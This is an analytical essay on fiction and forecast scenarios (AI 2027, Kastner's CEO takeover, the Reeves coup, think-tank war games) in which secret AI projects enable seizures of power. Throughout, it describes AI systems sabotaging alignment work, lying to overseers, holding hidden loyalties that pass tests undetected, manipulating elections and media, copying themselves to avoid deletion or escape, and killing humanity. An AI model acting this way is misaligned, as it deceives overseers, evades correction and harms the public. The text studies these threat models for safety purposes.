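6. He supplies an emergency. Vigilance kidnaps Garrison, Finch and several others and puts them on trial for spying on the public. A bomb then destroys the building, and Garrison authorises Samaritan in full.

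Greer turns out to have founded Vigilance himself. He anonymously recruited its leader, Peter Collier, in 2010, and Collier believes he is fighting surveillance. Once Samaritan is running, it identifies the members of Vigilance and the police kill them, which removes most of the people who could explain what happened.

Greer gets officials to help him without asking any of them to join a coup. The congressman thinks he is selling a favour, and Garrison thinks he is buying protection against terrorism from a contractor. Each decision looks like one the government could reverse. The plan is fragile because a theft, a leak, a bribe and a massacre must all succeed within a few months. Greer also kills several accomplices along the way, any of whom might have talked.

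In the fourth season, Samaritan also begins to capture politics. It rigs the election for governor of New York, and the winner collapses and dies at a public appearance, so her deputy takes office. Control, the official nominally in charge of Samaritan, finds a memo that Samaritan forged in her name, but Garrison will not listen to her. She comes to suspect that Greer plans to bomb the Supreme Court, but the clues turn out to be a test of her loyalty, and his men take her away. The A.V. Club's *Person of Interest YHWH* praised Control as a character who could have been a mere mouthpiece for surveillance but who in the end values people above her cause.

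In the final season, Finch releases a computer virus that cripples much of the world's computing and destroys both Samaritan and the original Machine. But Samaritan has kept a copy of itself in a Federal Reserve bank and tries to send it to a satellite, where a copy of the Machine finds and destroys it. The authorities blame Garrison for the disaster. CBS ordered only 13 episodes for the last season rather than the usual 22 or 23, so the story may have ended sooner than the writers wanted.

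### What the makers of *Person of Interest* intended

The series nearly left out its AI. Jonathan Nolan, its creator, recalled in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I* that somebody asked early on whether viewers needed to know about a machine at all, and fellow producer Greg Plageman insisted that they did. In the same interview, after the third-season finale, Nolan objected to calling Greer a fascist. Greer grew up under German bombing, spent his career fighting oppressive regimes, and concluded that "humans make terrible rulers". He wants Samaritan to govern, and when it starts up, he first asks for its commands.

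Nolan also disagreed with the idea that AI would converge on a single dominant system. He argued that life on Earth took many competing forms and expected AI to do the same. If so, no actor would get the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom describes. The comparison with evolution is weak, because a species seldom has the chance to suppress every later species as it emerges, while a superintelligence with a large lead might be able to suppress later AIs. Nolan acknowledged this possibility in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, where he said Samaritan might want to strangle its rivals "in the cradle".

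Some of the technical details came from people who were building AI. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), Nolan names Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, among those he consulted. Their advice may help explain why the characters spend so much time stealing generators and games consoles, whose graphics chips can run AI. Few earlier stories showed that a secret project would have to obtain computing power and electricity.

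About 14 million people watched a typical episode of the third season of *Person of Interest*. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, was a professional critic of surveillance and a fan of the series. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, he called it "the best possible kind of homework", though some episodes had made him cringe. Scholars have also written about the series, and *Tales from the cyborg society* places it in the culture of vigilance that followed the 2001 attacks. By the time it ended, Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* ranked it among the best science fiction series ever broadcast. According to Semafor, it never got much critical recognition during its run, but people now talk to Nolan about it more than about almost anything else he has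 made.

### Rulers who bypass the state

Nolan returned to the subject in *Westworld*, which he created with Lisa Joy for HBO. Most of the third season (2020) takes place in the mid-21st century, outside the robot theme park of the earlier seasons. Engerraund Serac, a very rich man who as a boy saw Paris destroyed, controls Rehoboam, a computer that on paper belongs to a data company, Incite. Rehoboam predicts the course of everyone's life and then makes the prediction come true, for instance by keeping good jobs from people it predicts will fail. Serac locks up the people it cannot predict, including his brother.

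The public does not know about any of this. Even Incite's nominal head, whose father Serac murdered, has no real access to the system. Serac does not need to hold office, because he can threaten politicians with Rehoboam's predictions about their future.

A rebel robot, Dolores, undoes the plan by sending people their own files. They read how and when Rehoboam predicts they will die, and riots break out. The last episode reveals that Serac rules only in name, because for years he has been repeating words that Rehoboam feeds him through an earpiece. Control of the system passes to Caleb, a former soldier, who tells it to erase itself. Critics were divided about the episode in which the files go out, and the finale had the lowest Rotten Tomatoes rating of any episode up to then.

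*Mountainhead* (2025), a satirical film by Jesse Armstrong, follows four rich friends staying at a mountain lodge during a weekend of global chaos. One of them, Venis, owns a social network whose new AI tools let anybody make convincing fake videos, which are setting off massacres. Another, Jeff, owns an AI that can recognise fakes. Neither AI is hidden. The friends start to see the chaos as an opportunity and talk about taking over failing countries, and perhaps the United States. They plan to replace governments and give little thought to persuading them.

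They hide a murder plot. Jeff has doubts, so the other three decide to kill him. Part of their motive is that one of them is dying of cancer and hopes faster progress will let him upload his mind to a computer. They bungle the attempt. Jeff finds out, signs over his company to save his life, and is discussing a new deal with Venis by the next day. Nobody outside the house learns of the attempt, and all four end the film about as powerful as before. Nolan has also come to worry about this kind of danger. Semafor quotes him as saying in 2024 that he fears humans "misusing or being misled by these technologies" rather than a robot.

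### Who is in control at the end

| Work | Actor | What the actor hides, and from whom | Officials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | A government | A defence computer, from the rival power | The President commissions it | The machine takes over |
| *Rainbows End* | An intelligence chief | Research on mind control, from allied agencies | He joins their inquiry and misleads it | The cover operation fails |
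| *Person of Interest* | A private intelligence firm | Its AI's purpose, from government and public | Bribery, a free trial and a staged attack | A virus and a rival AI destroy the system |
| *Westworld*, season 3 | The master of a data company | The steering of people's lives, from everyone | Threats | Exposure, riots and deletion |
| *Mountainhead* | Billionaires | A murder plot, from the victim and the public | They hope to replace them | They bungle the plot and keep their power |

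*Colossus* is the only one of these stories in which the machine plainly takes power against its builders' wishes. Greer deliberately gives power to Samaritan, which does not fit the usual division between human and AI takeovers, because a human seizes the power and the AI exercises it with his approval. Serac's case is harder to judge, since he seems to have consented at first and may no longer be able to tell his own wishes from Rehoboam's. Vaz and the billionaires never have to worry about disobedience, because what they control has no aims of its own.

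A character's wish to save the world is a poor guide to which of these outcomes will follow. Forbin's government wants to prevent a nuclear war, as do Vaz and Serac in their own ways, and the Omegas have similar hopes. Writers may prefer such characters because a sincere fanatic is more interesting than a thief. The motive also serves the plots by explaining why intelligent people would help, and why they would not stop when others began to die.

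### Does fiction make exposure look too likely?

A secret that nobody discovers gives a writer little to work with. If stories therefore tend to end in discovery, people who have learned about conspiracies mainly from fiction may expect real ones to be discovered too. The five works support part of this argument, since in each of them someone who opposes the plan finds out about it. By contrast, hardly anyone resists in Tegmark's story of the Omegas, and long stretches of it read like a business plan.

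Public exposure, as opposed to discovery by one opponent, brings the actor down only in *Westworld*. *Person of Interest* is especially pessimistic about it. When Vigilance publishes the truth about the Machine, the main result is that the government shuts down the Machine, the more restrained of the show's two systems. Collier believes he is broadcasting his trial to the world, but Greer has diverted the signal to an office across town. After the rigged election, a pollster correctly concludes that somebody has tampered with the votes, but Finch talks him out of it because Samaritan will kill him if he keeps believing it.

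Nolan explained this pessimism to Gizmodo by arguing that people have heard so many conspiracy theories that "we might refuse to believe" a real one on this scale. This is a screenwriter's guess, and events soon after the show began give some reason to doubt it. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance* points out that the first season included a young NSA analyst much like Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013. The fictional analyst has to run for his life and the public learns nothing, but Snowden's documents made front pages around the world and most people believed them. However, someone who merely suspected a secret superintelligence might have no documents to show.

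These five works suggest that fiction may mislead because the opponents usually discover the plot while they can still act, and often have extraordinary means of doing so. Finch's group has its own superhuman AI, the Machine, which is less advanced than Samaritan. The group survives the third season only because the Machine has arranged for Samaritan to overlook seven of them, and it wins in the end with the Machine's help. Dolores is herself a superhuman machine. In the scenario that Good and Bostrom describe, the actor is far ahead of every rival, so someone who discovered the secret late would have no superhuman AI on their side. The five works were picked for their resemblance to the Omega story, so they cannot show how often fictional plots come to light.

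## Forecast-style scenarios in which a company leader takes power

*AI 2027* (April 2025) follows an invented company month by month and then splits into two endings. In one, an AI seizes power, and in the other, a small committee controls an obedient superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and the blogger Scott Alexander chose the events by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Alexander also rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In October 2025 Alex Kastner wrote a variant, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, in which one man gets control instead.

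In an interview for *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the authors tried to get the main points right and then committed to specifics, even improbable ones. For example, they had to give the AI a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of that set at perhaps 10% or 20%.

### OpenBrain and the two endings

OpenBrain is the leading American AI company in the story. By early 2027, its best model is Agent-2, and very few people know what it can do: the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. The public sees only weaker models. Unlike Tegmark's Omegas, OpenBrain keeps the White House informed, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it and would be angry to find out later. China steals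 Agent-2 in February, so OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is never far behind.

In March, OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, which programs better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the world's best programmers at thirty times human speed. Overall progress in AI methods only quadruples, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit it. Progress speeds up much more with Agent-4, which can also do the research.

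Agent-4 has aims of its own. OpenBrain's safety team notices signs that it is secretly sabotaging alignment work, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House, which fears the company's power as well as its AI, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also wants to replace the chief executive, but backs off when the staff protest. The committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

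In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own aims. The government deploys that successor throughout its agencies and military to stay ahead of China. By 2030 the AIs run nearly everything, and they kill almost everyone. The authors wrote this ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Dozens of outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and get it shut down. OpenBrain goes back to a safer design, Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but researchers can see what it is plotting. They use it to develop better-behaved successors, one of which, Safer-4, reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

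Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but they could not come up with one they found realistic because the race with China left too little time. He agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown.

### The Oversight Committee

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and the President makes up for this with computing power from other companies. In November 2027 he uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. They sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. In return, their leaders get a place in the new structure. The committee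 ends up with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

Some of these people fantasise about ruling the world. OpenBrain's rulebook for its AIs, the Spec, is vague about who gives the orders, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few insiders could try to make the AIs secretly loyal to them. In *AI 2027* nobody does, because some members have scruples and the rest fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them. The plan would also be hard to hide, because researchers who can detect an AI's plans for rebellion can also detect its hidden loyalties.

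The committee then requires its full approval for any change to the Spec and lets every member see the records of every conversation with the AIs. Access to the records stops a member from privately getting a superintelligence's help in plotting against the others. This partly remedies the repeated splits that Bostrom described. A faction can still form, but it has to scheme without the AI, while its opponents can ask the AI for advice.

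In the 2028 presidential election, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the President and several of his allies sit on the committee. The committee decides to give both parties equal help, partly on principle and partly because somebody would probably expose any favoritism. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he speaks vaguely of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control, but the public is mostly satisfied with the Vice President's answer, and he wins.

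The authors do not think this can last, because people will eventually understand how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee must then give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, and the authors find both outcomes plausible. If the members disagree, the AIs will not all act for one side, so Congress can gain real influence. But some members may have broken the law while gaining power and fear what a superintelligent investigator would find if they lost control. The AI might also offer them a plan that is peaceful and almost certain to work, which few plotters in history have had.

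A short summary on the *AI 2027* website labels this ending the "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", although no coup takes place and cures for diseases and a basic income follow. The label is fair because, even after an election has brought in a new President, ten to twenty people, only a few of them chosen by voters, still decide whether elections will continue to matter.

### What the authors have revised

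Most of the revisions concern dates. When the scenario came out, its authors regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years for the decisive advances, but several of them had a later median, the date by which they gave the advance an even chance of happening. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. In July 2025, a note in *AI 2027* moved the forecast median a year and a half later. Newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their predictions, and in January 2026 AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in those reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

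The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo changed his median for automated programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which they wrote with Brendan Halstead, put it at 70–90%. The worst numerical miss was public concern about AI, which in one survey had not risen as the story predicted. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, but saw no sign that it had.

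The latest and largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. This means, roughly, AI that the company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how fast Anthropic was advancing, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put the acceleration five months earlier than in the story.

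None of this changes how likely a given executive is to want to seize power, but it does affect how long other people would have to notice. In the story, the government sets up its committee only after Agent-4 is at work, and an equally fast transition in reality would leave officials about as little time. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a separate proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of.

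### How Kastner's chief executive gets control

Kastner keeps the original story's OpenBrain, AI models and pace. The main difference is that the AIs do what their developers intend, so the danger comes from one of those developers.

The chief executive founded the company to cure cancer, repair the climate and perhaps make people immortal. By July 2027, he is certain that superintelligence is close and that the government will soon realise this. Officials might then nationalise OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. Kastner compares the chief executive's position to that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. The chief executive does not want the government to push him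 aside, both because he wants a good future for humanity and because he likes being in charge.

OpenBrain's leader considers giving the company's AIs a secret loyalty to himself. He lacks the skill to do it and does not dare ask an engineer for help with something that might be treason. But Agent-3 now does most of the company's research, and he has private use of a version that never refuses a request. In August, with officials calling for more oversight, he tells it to instill the loyalty. The company's safeguards are too weak to stop him. Agent-4 appears to follow the Spec, but it serves his interests, and nobody else knows.

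He has not yet decided to rule anything. He tells himself that it is better to act now and work out later whether and how to use the loyal AIs. This is one of the more believable parts of the story, because it is a much smaller step than deciding to become a dictator. He can think of the loyalty as insurance against a clumsy government.

Within months, the President creates an oversight committee much like the one in *AI 2027*. The chief executive loses his special access and becomes one voter among several, but this makes no difference because the AI is already loyal to him. Several committee members consider taking more power for themselves. Agent-4 dissuades them by exaggerating the risks, and they settle for a nominal share of control. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to be loyal to the chief executive too.

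In early 2028, the chief executive's American rivals are three to six months behind, but their AIs compete with his for influence and might notice what Agent-5 is doing. On Agent-5's advice, the committee urges the government to put all the country's compute into a single project to stay ahead of China. The President agrees. Officially the companies become partners, but Agent-5 now runs in all their data centres. The other chief executives distrust their new partner and insist on having their own AIs examine Agent-5. Those AIs find nothing, because Agent-5 is far more capable than they are. The other chief executives remain suspicious, but they are also envious, and officials attribute their suspicion to envy.

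By the end of the year, businesses, government departments and the armed forces depend on Agent-5. It writes the chief executive's speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post online. It helps other ambitious people too, but slightly less well, and it gives his opponents bad advice at critical moments. It also runs the software that selects what people see on most social media, and uses it to show them slightly more good news about him and slightly less bad news. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser.

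From this position, he replaces the other presidential advisers one at a time with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan while the emperor ruled in name only. Chinese diplomats reach agreements with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands. Agent-5 lets the public learn of his power gradually. Congress passes a disastrous law, then repeals it on his advice. People joke that he runs the country, then say it seriously, and eventually take it for granted. He leads a new Department of Space and effectively owns much of what humanity later settles.

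Kastner included a military coup in an earlier draft but removed it because he thought an AI able to defeat the army could probably find a less heavy-handed way to take power. He also sketches a legal route to the presidency, based on that of Gerald Ford, who became president in 1974 without having won a national election. The Vice President resigns over a real or invented scandal, the President nominates the company's chief executive as a replacement, and the chief executive becomes president when the President also leaves office.

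People in this world have peace, new medicines and plenty of goods, as they do under the Omegas. Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could be far worse, with brainwashing, a harsher police state or genocide. The ending depends on the temperament of a man who grows more megalomaniacal as the story goes on.

### Four assumptions, two of them in tension

Kastner states four conditions that the story needs:

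- Alignment works, so the most capable AIs have the aims their developers meant them to have.
- It is much harder to check an AI's aims than to instil them, so nobody catches the coup while it is under way.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes it when the chance comes.

He leaves readers to judge how doubtful the last one is. Assuming no AI takeover, his colleagues' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%.

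Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can determine an AI's aims, it is hard to know whether the training worked. They are not strictly contradictory. A training method might succeed even though its users cannot confirm that it has. Researchers might also have tested it on weaker models whose aims they could check, and hoped it would keep working on stronger ones. Or good tests might exist, but nobody runs them because they are in a hurry or managers have other priorities. In that last case the tension largely disappears, because the problem is organisational rather than scientific.

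Like other conspirators, the chief executive cannot ask his experts to check whether Agent-4 is loyal to him. Any evidence he has comes from Agent-3, the same system he relied on to make Agent-4 loyal.

*AI 2027* contains the other combinations. Agent-4 has the wrong aims and people cannot read them, which leads to disaster in the race ending. Safer-1 also has the wrong aims, but people can read them, so it is trapped. Safer-2 has the right aims, and people can read them. A secret loyalty would be unlikely to stay hidden in Safer-2, because the methods that reveal a rebellious AI would also reveal a secretly loyal one. The chief executive therefore needs researchers to learn how to shape an AI's aims but not how to read them, and the same laboratories usually work on both.

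Kastner's scenario also depends on alignment succeeding early. He thinks the scenario becomes less likely if alignment turns out to be so hard that only a government-led slowdown can solve it, because officials would then be watching the company closely. He notes that many safety researchers at the leading companies are less confident than their colleagues that alignment will work at all.

One reader also argued that an AI with a secret loyalty has to hide its aims from its overseers and pass them on to its successor unnoticed. The same skills would work for any aims. By giving Agent-4 a reason to deceive everyone else, the chief executive has produced a system that can pass on whatever aims it likes, including some he never chose.

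### Why a loyal AI and a scheming one look alike

Suppose Agent-5 is not loyal and intends to get rid of the chief executive once it no longer needs him. Until then it needs him as a figurehead, so it would still write him excellent speeches, weaken his rivals and help one of his allies win the presidency. It would also pass the same tests as a loyal Agent-5. Kastner concludes that the two cases look basically identical from the outside, and the chief executive sees little more than anyone else.

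Suppose the leader begins 80% sure that the AI is loyal, which means odds of 4 to 1. New evidence should change those odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Good advice and clean tests are about equally likely whether the AI is loyal or scheming, so even after ten years of success he should still be only about 80% sure. He might learn more by giving an order that would work against a scheming AI's goals, but a superhumanly persuasive adviser can usually keep him from giving one.

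Waiting does not help him either. In the race ending, as Lifland explained to AXRP, the AIs cooperate until they have enough robots to survive without people, and then attack. The first clear sign of disloyalty may therefore come too late for him to act.

A seizure of power also does not require the AI to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues point out that people might stage a coup with AIs that only pretend to obey them, and that the coup might well succeed until the AIs took power for themselves. To take power, the chief executive only needs to believe Kastner's first assumption, though it must be true for him to keep power.

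Kastner hopes this uncertainty will deter people. It might deter a cautious person, but the chief executive in his scenario trusts his own judgement, believes he has little time and expects somebody worse to take over if he hesitates.

Because secret loyalties resemble misalignment, a company that can detect hidden aims does not need to know in advance whether they came from a plotter or from a training accident. Kastner believes that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent secret loyalties considerably more easily than misalignment. He wants the public and the government to know what happens inside the companies, and he wants all employees supervised, including the most senior. He also suggests that the most powerful AIs should follow the company's published rules even in internal use. In his scenario, this would have prevented the chief executive from having an assistant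 that never refuses.

### How far can favouritism shift the odds?

The story may be weakest in explaining how a company leader with a loyal AI gains control of the country. One reader objected that Agent-5 does surprisingly little. It gives opponents slightly worse advice and tilts the media slightly, never enough for anyone to notice. The reader doubted that this could raise the odds of a chief executive becoming the real ruler more than about tenfold.

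Whether ten is enough depends on where he starts.

| His chance without the AI's favouritism | Odds | Odds multiplied by ten | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |

The reader thought the chief executive's starting chance was very small, and doubted that TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service, could ever have used its algorithm to put a candidate friendly to Beijing in power, even one who started in as strong a position. The reader argued that too many people fight hard over who governs, and that the losers would see that something was wrong. The AI would then have to manipulate people fairly openly and discredit anyone who complained, which would be a different and riskier plan than the one in the story.

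Kastner replied that Agent-5 could do far more than a single video service. It works all over the internet at once, and it can learn what persuades each person and tailor its messages to them. Social media and disinformation already shape many opinions, he argued, even though nothing so purposeful directs them. The chief executive also starts out richer, more famous and more powerful than an ordinary candidate, and he can take credit for the new medicines and cheap goods that Agent-5 brings about. Another commenter added that Agent-5 consists of millions of copies, so each might need only the skill of a very good human politician.

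The reader saw a problem with the point about the chief executive's fame. If he already has a 10% chance without any secret loyalty, the reader argued, that is alarming enough, and the loyalty distracts from the main danger. But the reader conceded that the manipulation would probably work with an AI like Agent-5, which *AI 2027* rates as wildly superhuman at politics.

The two sides disagree mostly about how good at politics an AI can become within a year or so, and how much that skill can achieve. The story assumes a high level of skill. A different commenter noticed that it also switches between two kinds of influence. Research on persuasion deals largely with shifting the average opinion of large groups, but the chief executive's plan also requires getting particular people to do particular things, such as persuading a committee member to drop a plot or a president to hand over compute.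 The commenter knew of no evidence that an AI could reliably do this.

Besides persuasion, the plan relies on officials' own reasons to merge the companies and use the best AI, above all their fear of China. An adviser that everybody trusts can also achieve a great deal by choosing which options to present. Another reader suggested that biased experiments might sway a company's decisions more than eloquence.

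### Dr Nathan Reeves and the direct route

Davidson and colleagues tell a five-paragraph story in which a coup succeeds by force. In 2030, the American government combines its AI research in Project Prometheus and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority to run it. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else may use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

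No outside organisation can detect the AIs' loyalty to Reeves, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on his AIs. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. The generals cannot stop him, and he declares himself head of state, promising "a more rational governance structure".

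In the story, three risks reinforce one another. AIs that openly obey Reeves replace the staff who might have objected. His exclusive access to the best of them gives him a strategy and the means to carry it out, and the secret loyalty then extends his control to an army he does not command. Kastner's chief executive goes through similar stages and has similar motives, since both men fear what the government will do with their inventions.

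| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kastner's scenario | The Reeves case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | A committee of executives and officials | The head of a company | The head of a government project |
| Whom the AIs obey | The committee | The chief executive, secretly | Reeves, openly in the project and secretly in the army |
| What the government does | Shares control | Sets up oversight too late | Creates the project and gives him authority |
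| How power changes hands | The committee already holds it and may or may not give it up | Through advice, media and an allied president | Robots surround the White House |
| What the public sees | A normal election | A popular man becoming indispensable | A coup |

Reeves's plan requires more automation than the chief executive's. It works only once machines do enough of the fighting that human soldiers cannot stop them, and only if the army gets those machines from a single source. But Reeves does not have to win over voters, so the objection about favouritism does not apply to him. His scenario also weakens the case for a government takeover of the leading company to keep its chief executive in check. The government would still have to put somebody in charge, and that person could end up with more compute and fewer rivals than any executive has.

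The three stories have much in common, but they are not independent. *AI 2027* refers readers to the report by Davidson and colleagues for more on seizures of power. Kastner draws heavily on that report, thanks its authors for comments, and had Alexander's help with some of the writing.

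## Scenarios and war games in which a state is the actor

Dr Reeves has to hide his plan from the government that employs him, but a head of government who wanted the same power would have much less to hide. States routinely classify military research, and staff who talk about it can go to prison, so a secret AI programme would not need a film company as cover. The state also has tax revenue, police and an army, while the Omegas have to spend years building substitutes for them.

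Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, asks whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might become a world government by default. It considers a company the least likely actor to get that far, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over once it looks dangerous. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. These measures would work less well against an alliance that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

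A head of government still faces two kinds of opponent, domestic (courts, legislatures and voters) and foreign (other states). Most written scenarios concentrate on one or the other.

### A classified national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He expected an arrangement more like the Pentagon's dealings with large defence contractors than outright nationalisation, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. He thought that private companies could not protect their work from foreign spies, and that superintelligence should be under a military chain of command rather than a chief executive.

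In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But as of December 2026, the strongest known American models still come from competing private companies, although the government has begun to intervene in their release. The dates Aschenbrenner gave have not yet passed, and a well-run classified project would not be visible anyway.

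Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe such a project in *Advanced AI*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Arms race", the leading American company, FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. The President fears that China will overtake the United States and brings the three leading companies together in government-owned data centres with no internet connection. Only 200 trusted employees and officials know about the project. Other staff hear vague lies and work more and more on commercial products.

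China discovers the project almost at once and merges its own companies into a state consortium. Satellite pictures of building sites and the sudden silence of well-known Chinese researchers on social media reveal the consortium to the world. The American government and companies deny having anything similar. About a year after the American project began, European intelligence finds out about it, and the President of the European Commission hints at it in a speech.

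The exposure hardly slows the project down. Officials and company heads tell Congress as little as possible, and protests achieve nothing. A company in this position would have to fear its government, but here the government owns the project and can present the secrecy as a duty.

### An autocracy that gets ahead

Aschenbrenner's greatest political fear was that a dictatorship would get superintelligence first. With robots, the ruler would no longer depend on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, as with the bracelets in Tegmark's totalitarian version. He thought China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing American research.

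In "Arms race", Chinese intelligence puts off stealing American AI models because the Americans will tighten their security after a theft, and a later theft will yield better models. In 2027, it copies several models with help from an insider who has worked at FrontierAI for two years. The Americans soon notice but say nothing in public while they prepare to retaliate.

By June, China has caught up, but within a year it is falling behind again. The stolen models run inefficiently on Chinese chips, and China keeps them out of its military systems in case somebody has tampered with them. Theft can let a follower catch up, but to overtake the leader, the follower must improve the stolen models faster than the people who made them. In this scenario, China has worse hardware and lacks much of the practical knowledge that American engineers never wrote down.

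China's President comes to believe that the United States will soon be able to neutralise Chinese nuclear weapons. He offers a pause in military AI, linked to China's conduct towards Taiwan, but the Americans refuse because neither side could verify it. In one ending he invades Taiwan, and the war spreads to data centres in both countries. In the other he blockades the island and threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the Americans agree to pause some of their military programmes. In both endings, China acts before the leading American project can use its full advantage. Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart leaves out this possibility, since the follower does nothing before the leader disables it.

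### An elected leader and a leading company

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, described a scenario in which the threat to a democracy comes from its own head of state. The leader brings AI into the civil service and the armed forces, and insists that developers train it to obey the leader personally rather than the constitution or the law. The leader later cancels an election. By then, AI systems that will break the law on the leader's behalf make up a large share of the government's workforce.

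Kastner's chief executive has to hide his AI's loyalty from everyone, but a head of state might not need to, because choosing what the government buys is part of the job. AI may also have replaced the officials and court employees who would have resisted, and it may have no way to report wrongdoing. The decisive step, choosing whom the AI obeys, may come years before the leader does anything plainly illegal.

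Such a leader still needs a company willing to supply the AI. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the online edition of the scenarios, describes an alliance between the US government and leading companies in "Take-off". The government backs the companies, places officials on their boards and has the National Security Agency vet their staff. FrontierAI's executives spend more and more time in classified meetings. When a whistleblower goes public, a sophisticated smear campaign follows.

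The President and the chief executive are on friendly terms, but the President worries about how much power the company is accumulating. He asks it to make its best internal model, Pantheon, available to the public, and offers government contracts and fewer legal obstacles in return. The chief executive refuses until Pantheon persuades him. The alliance therefore ends up spreading the technology. Any such partnership plausibly has this weakness, because only one partner can have final control of the AI and each has reason to fear that it will be the other.

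Hadshar also described a version in which the companies win. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI run by the companies. Voters who no longer have jobs support whoever promises the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

### Centralised and decentralised futures

The five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the best of it.

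| Scenario | Who has the best AI | How long others are shut out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arms race" | Two state projects | China learns of the American project almost at once, the public after about a year | War |
| "Diplomacy", second ending | A few companies under American and Chinese control | More than two years | A hidden race between the two states |
| "Take-off" | Two companies, then many users | A rival answers Pantheon within two months | Terrorism and loss of control to AI |
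| "Plateau", second ending | Several companies, then anyone | A rival catches up within four months | Crime and disinformation |

"Diplomacy" is the most instructive for secret projects, because nobody in it sets out to build one. Instead, a measure against misuse produces the gap between secret and public AI that an actor would need. After an AI copies itself to rented servers and starts stealing money, the United States and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but they let development continue. In the second ending, outside safety researchers can study only older systems, while the companies and the two governments keep improving the new ones. By 2031 FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of AI researchers at fifty times human speed, and a new President allows it to use some of them in classified data centres.

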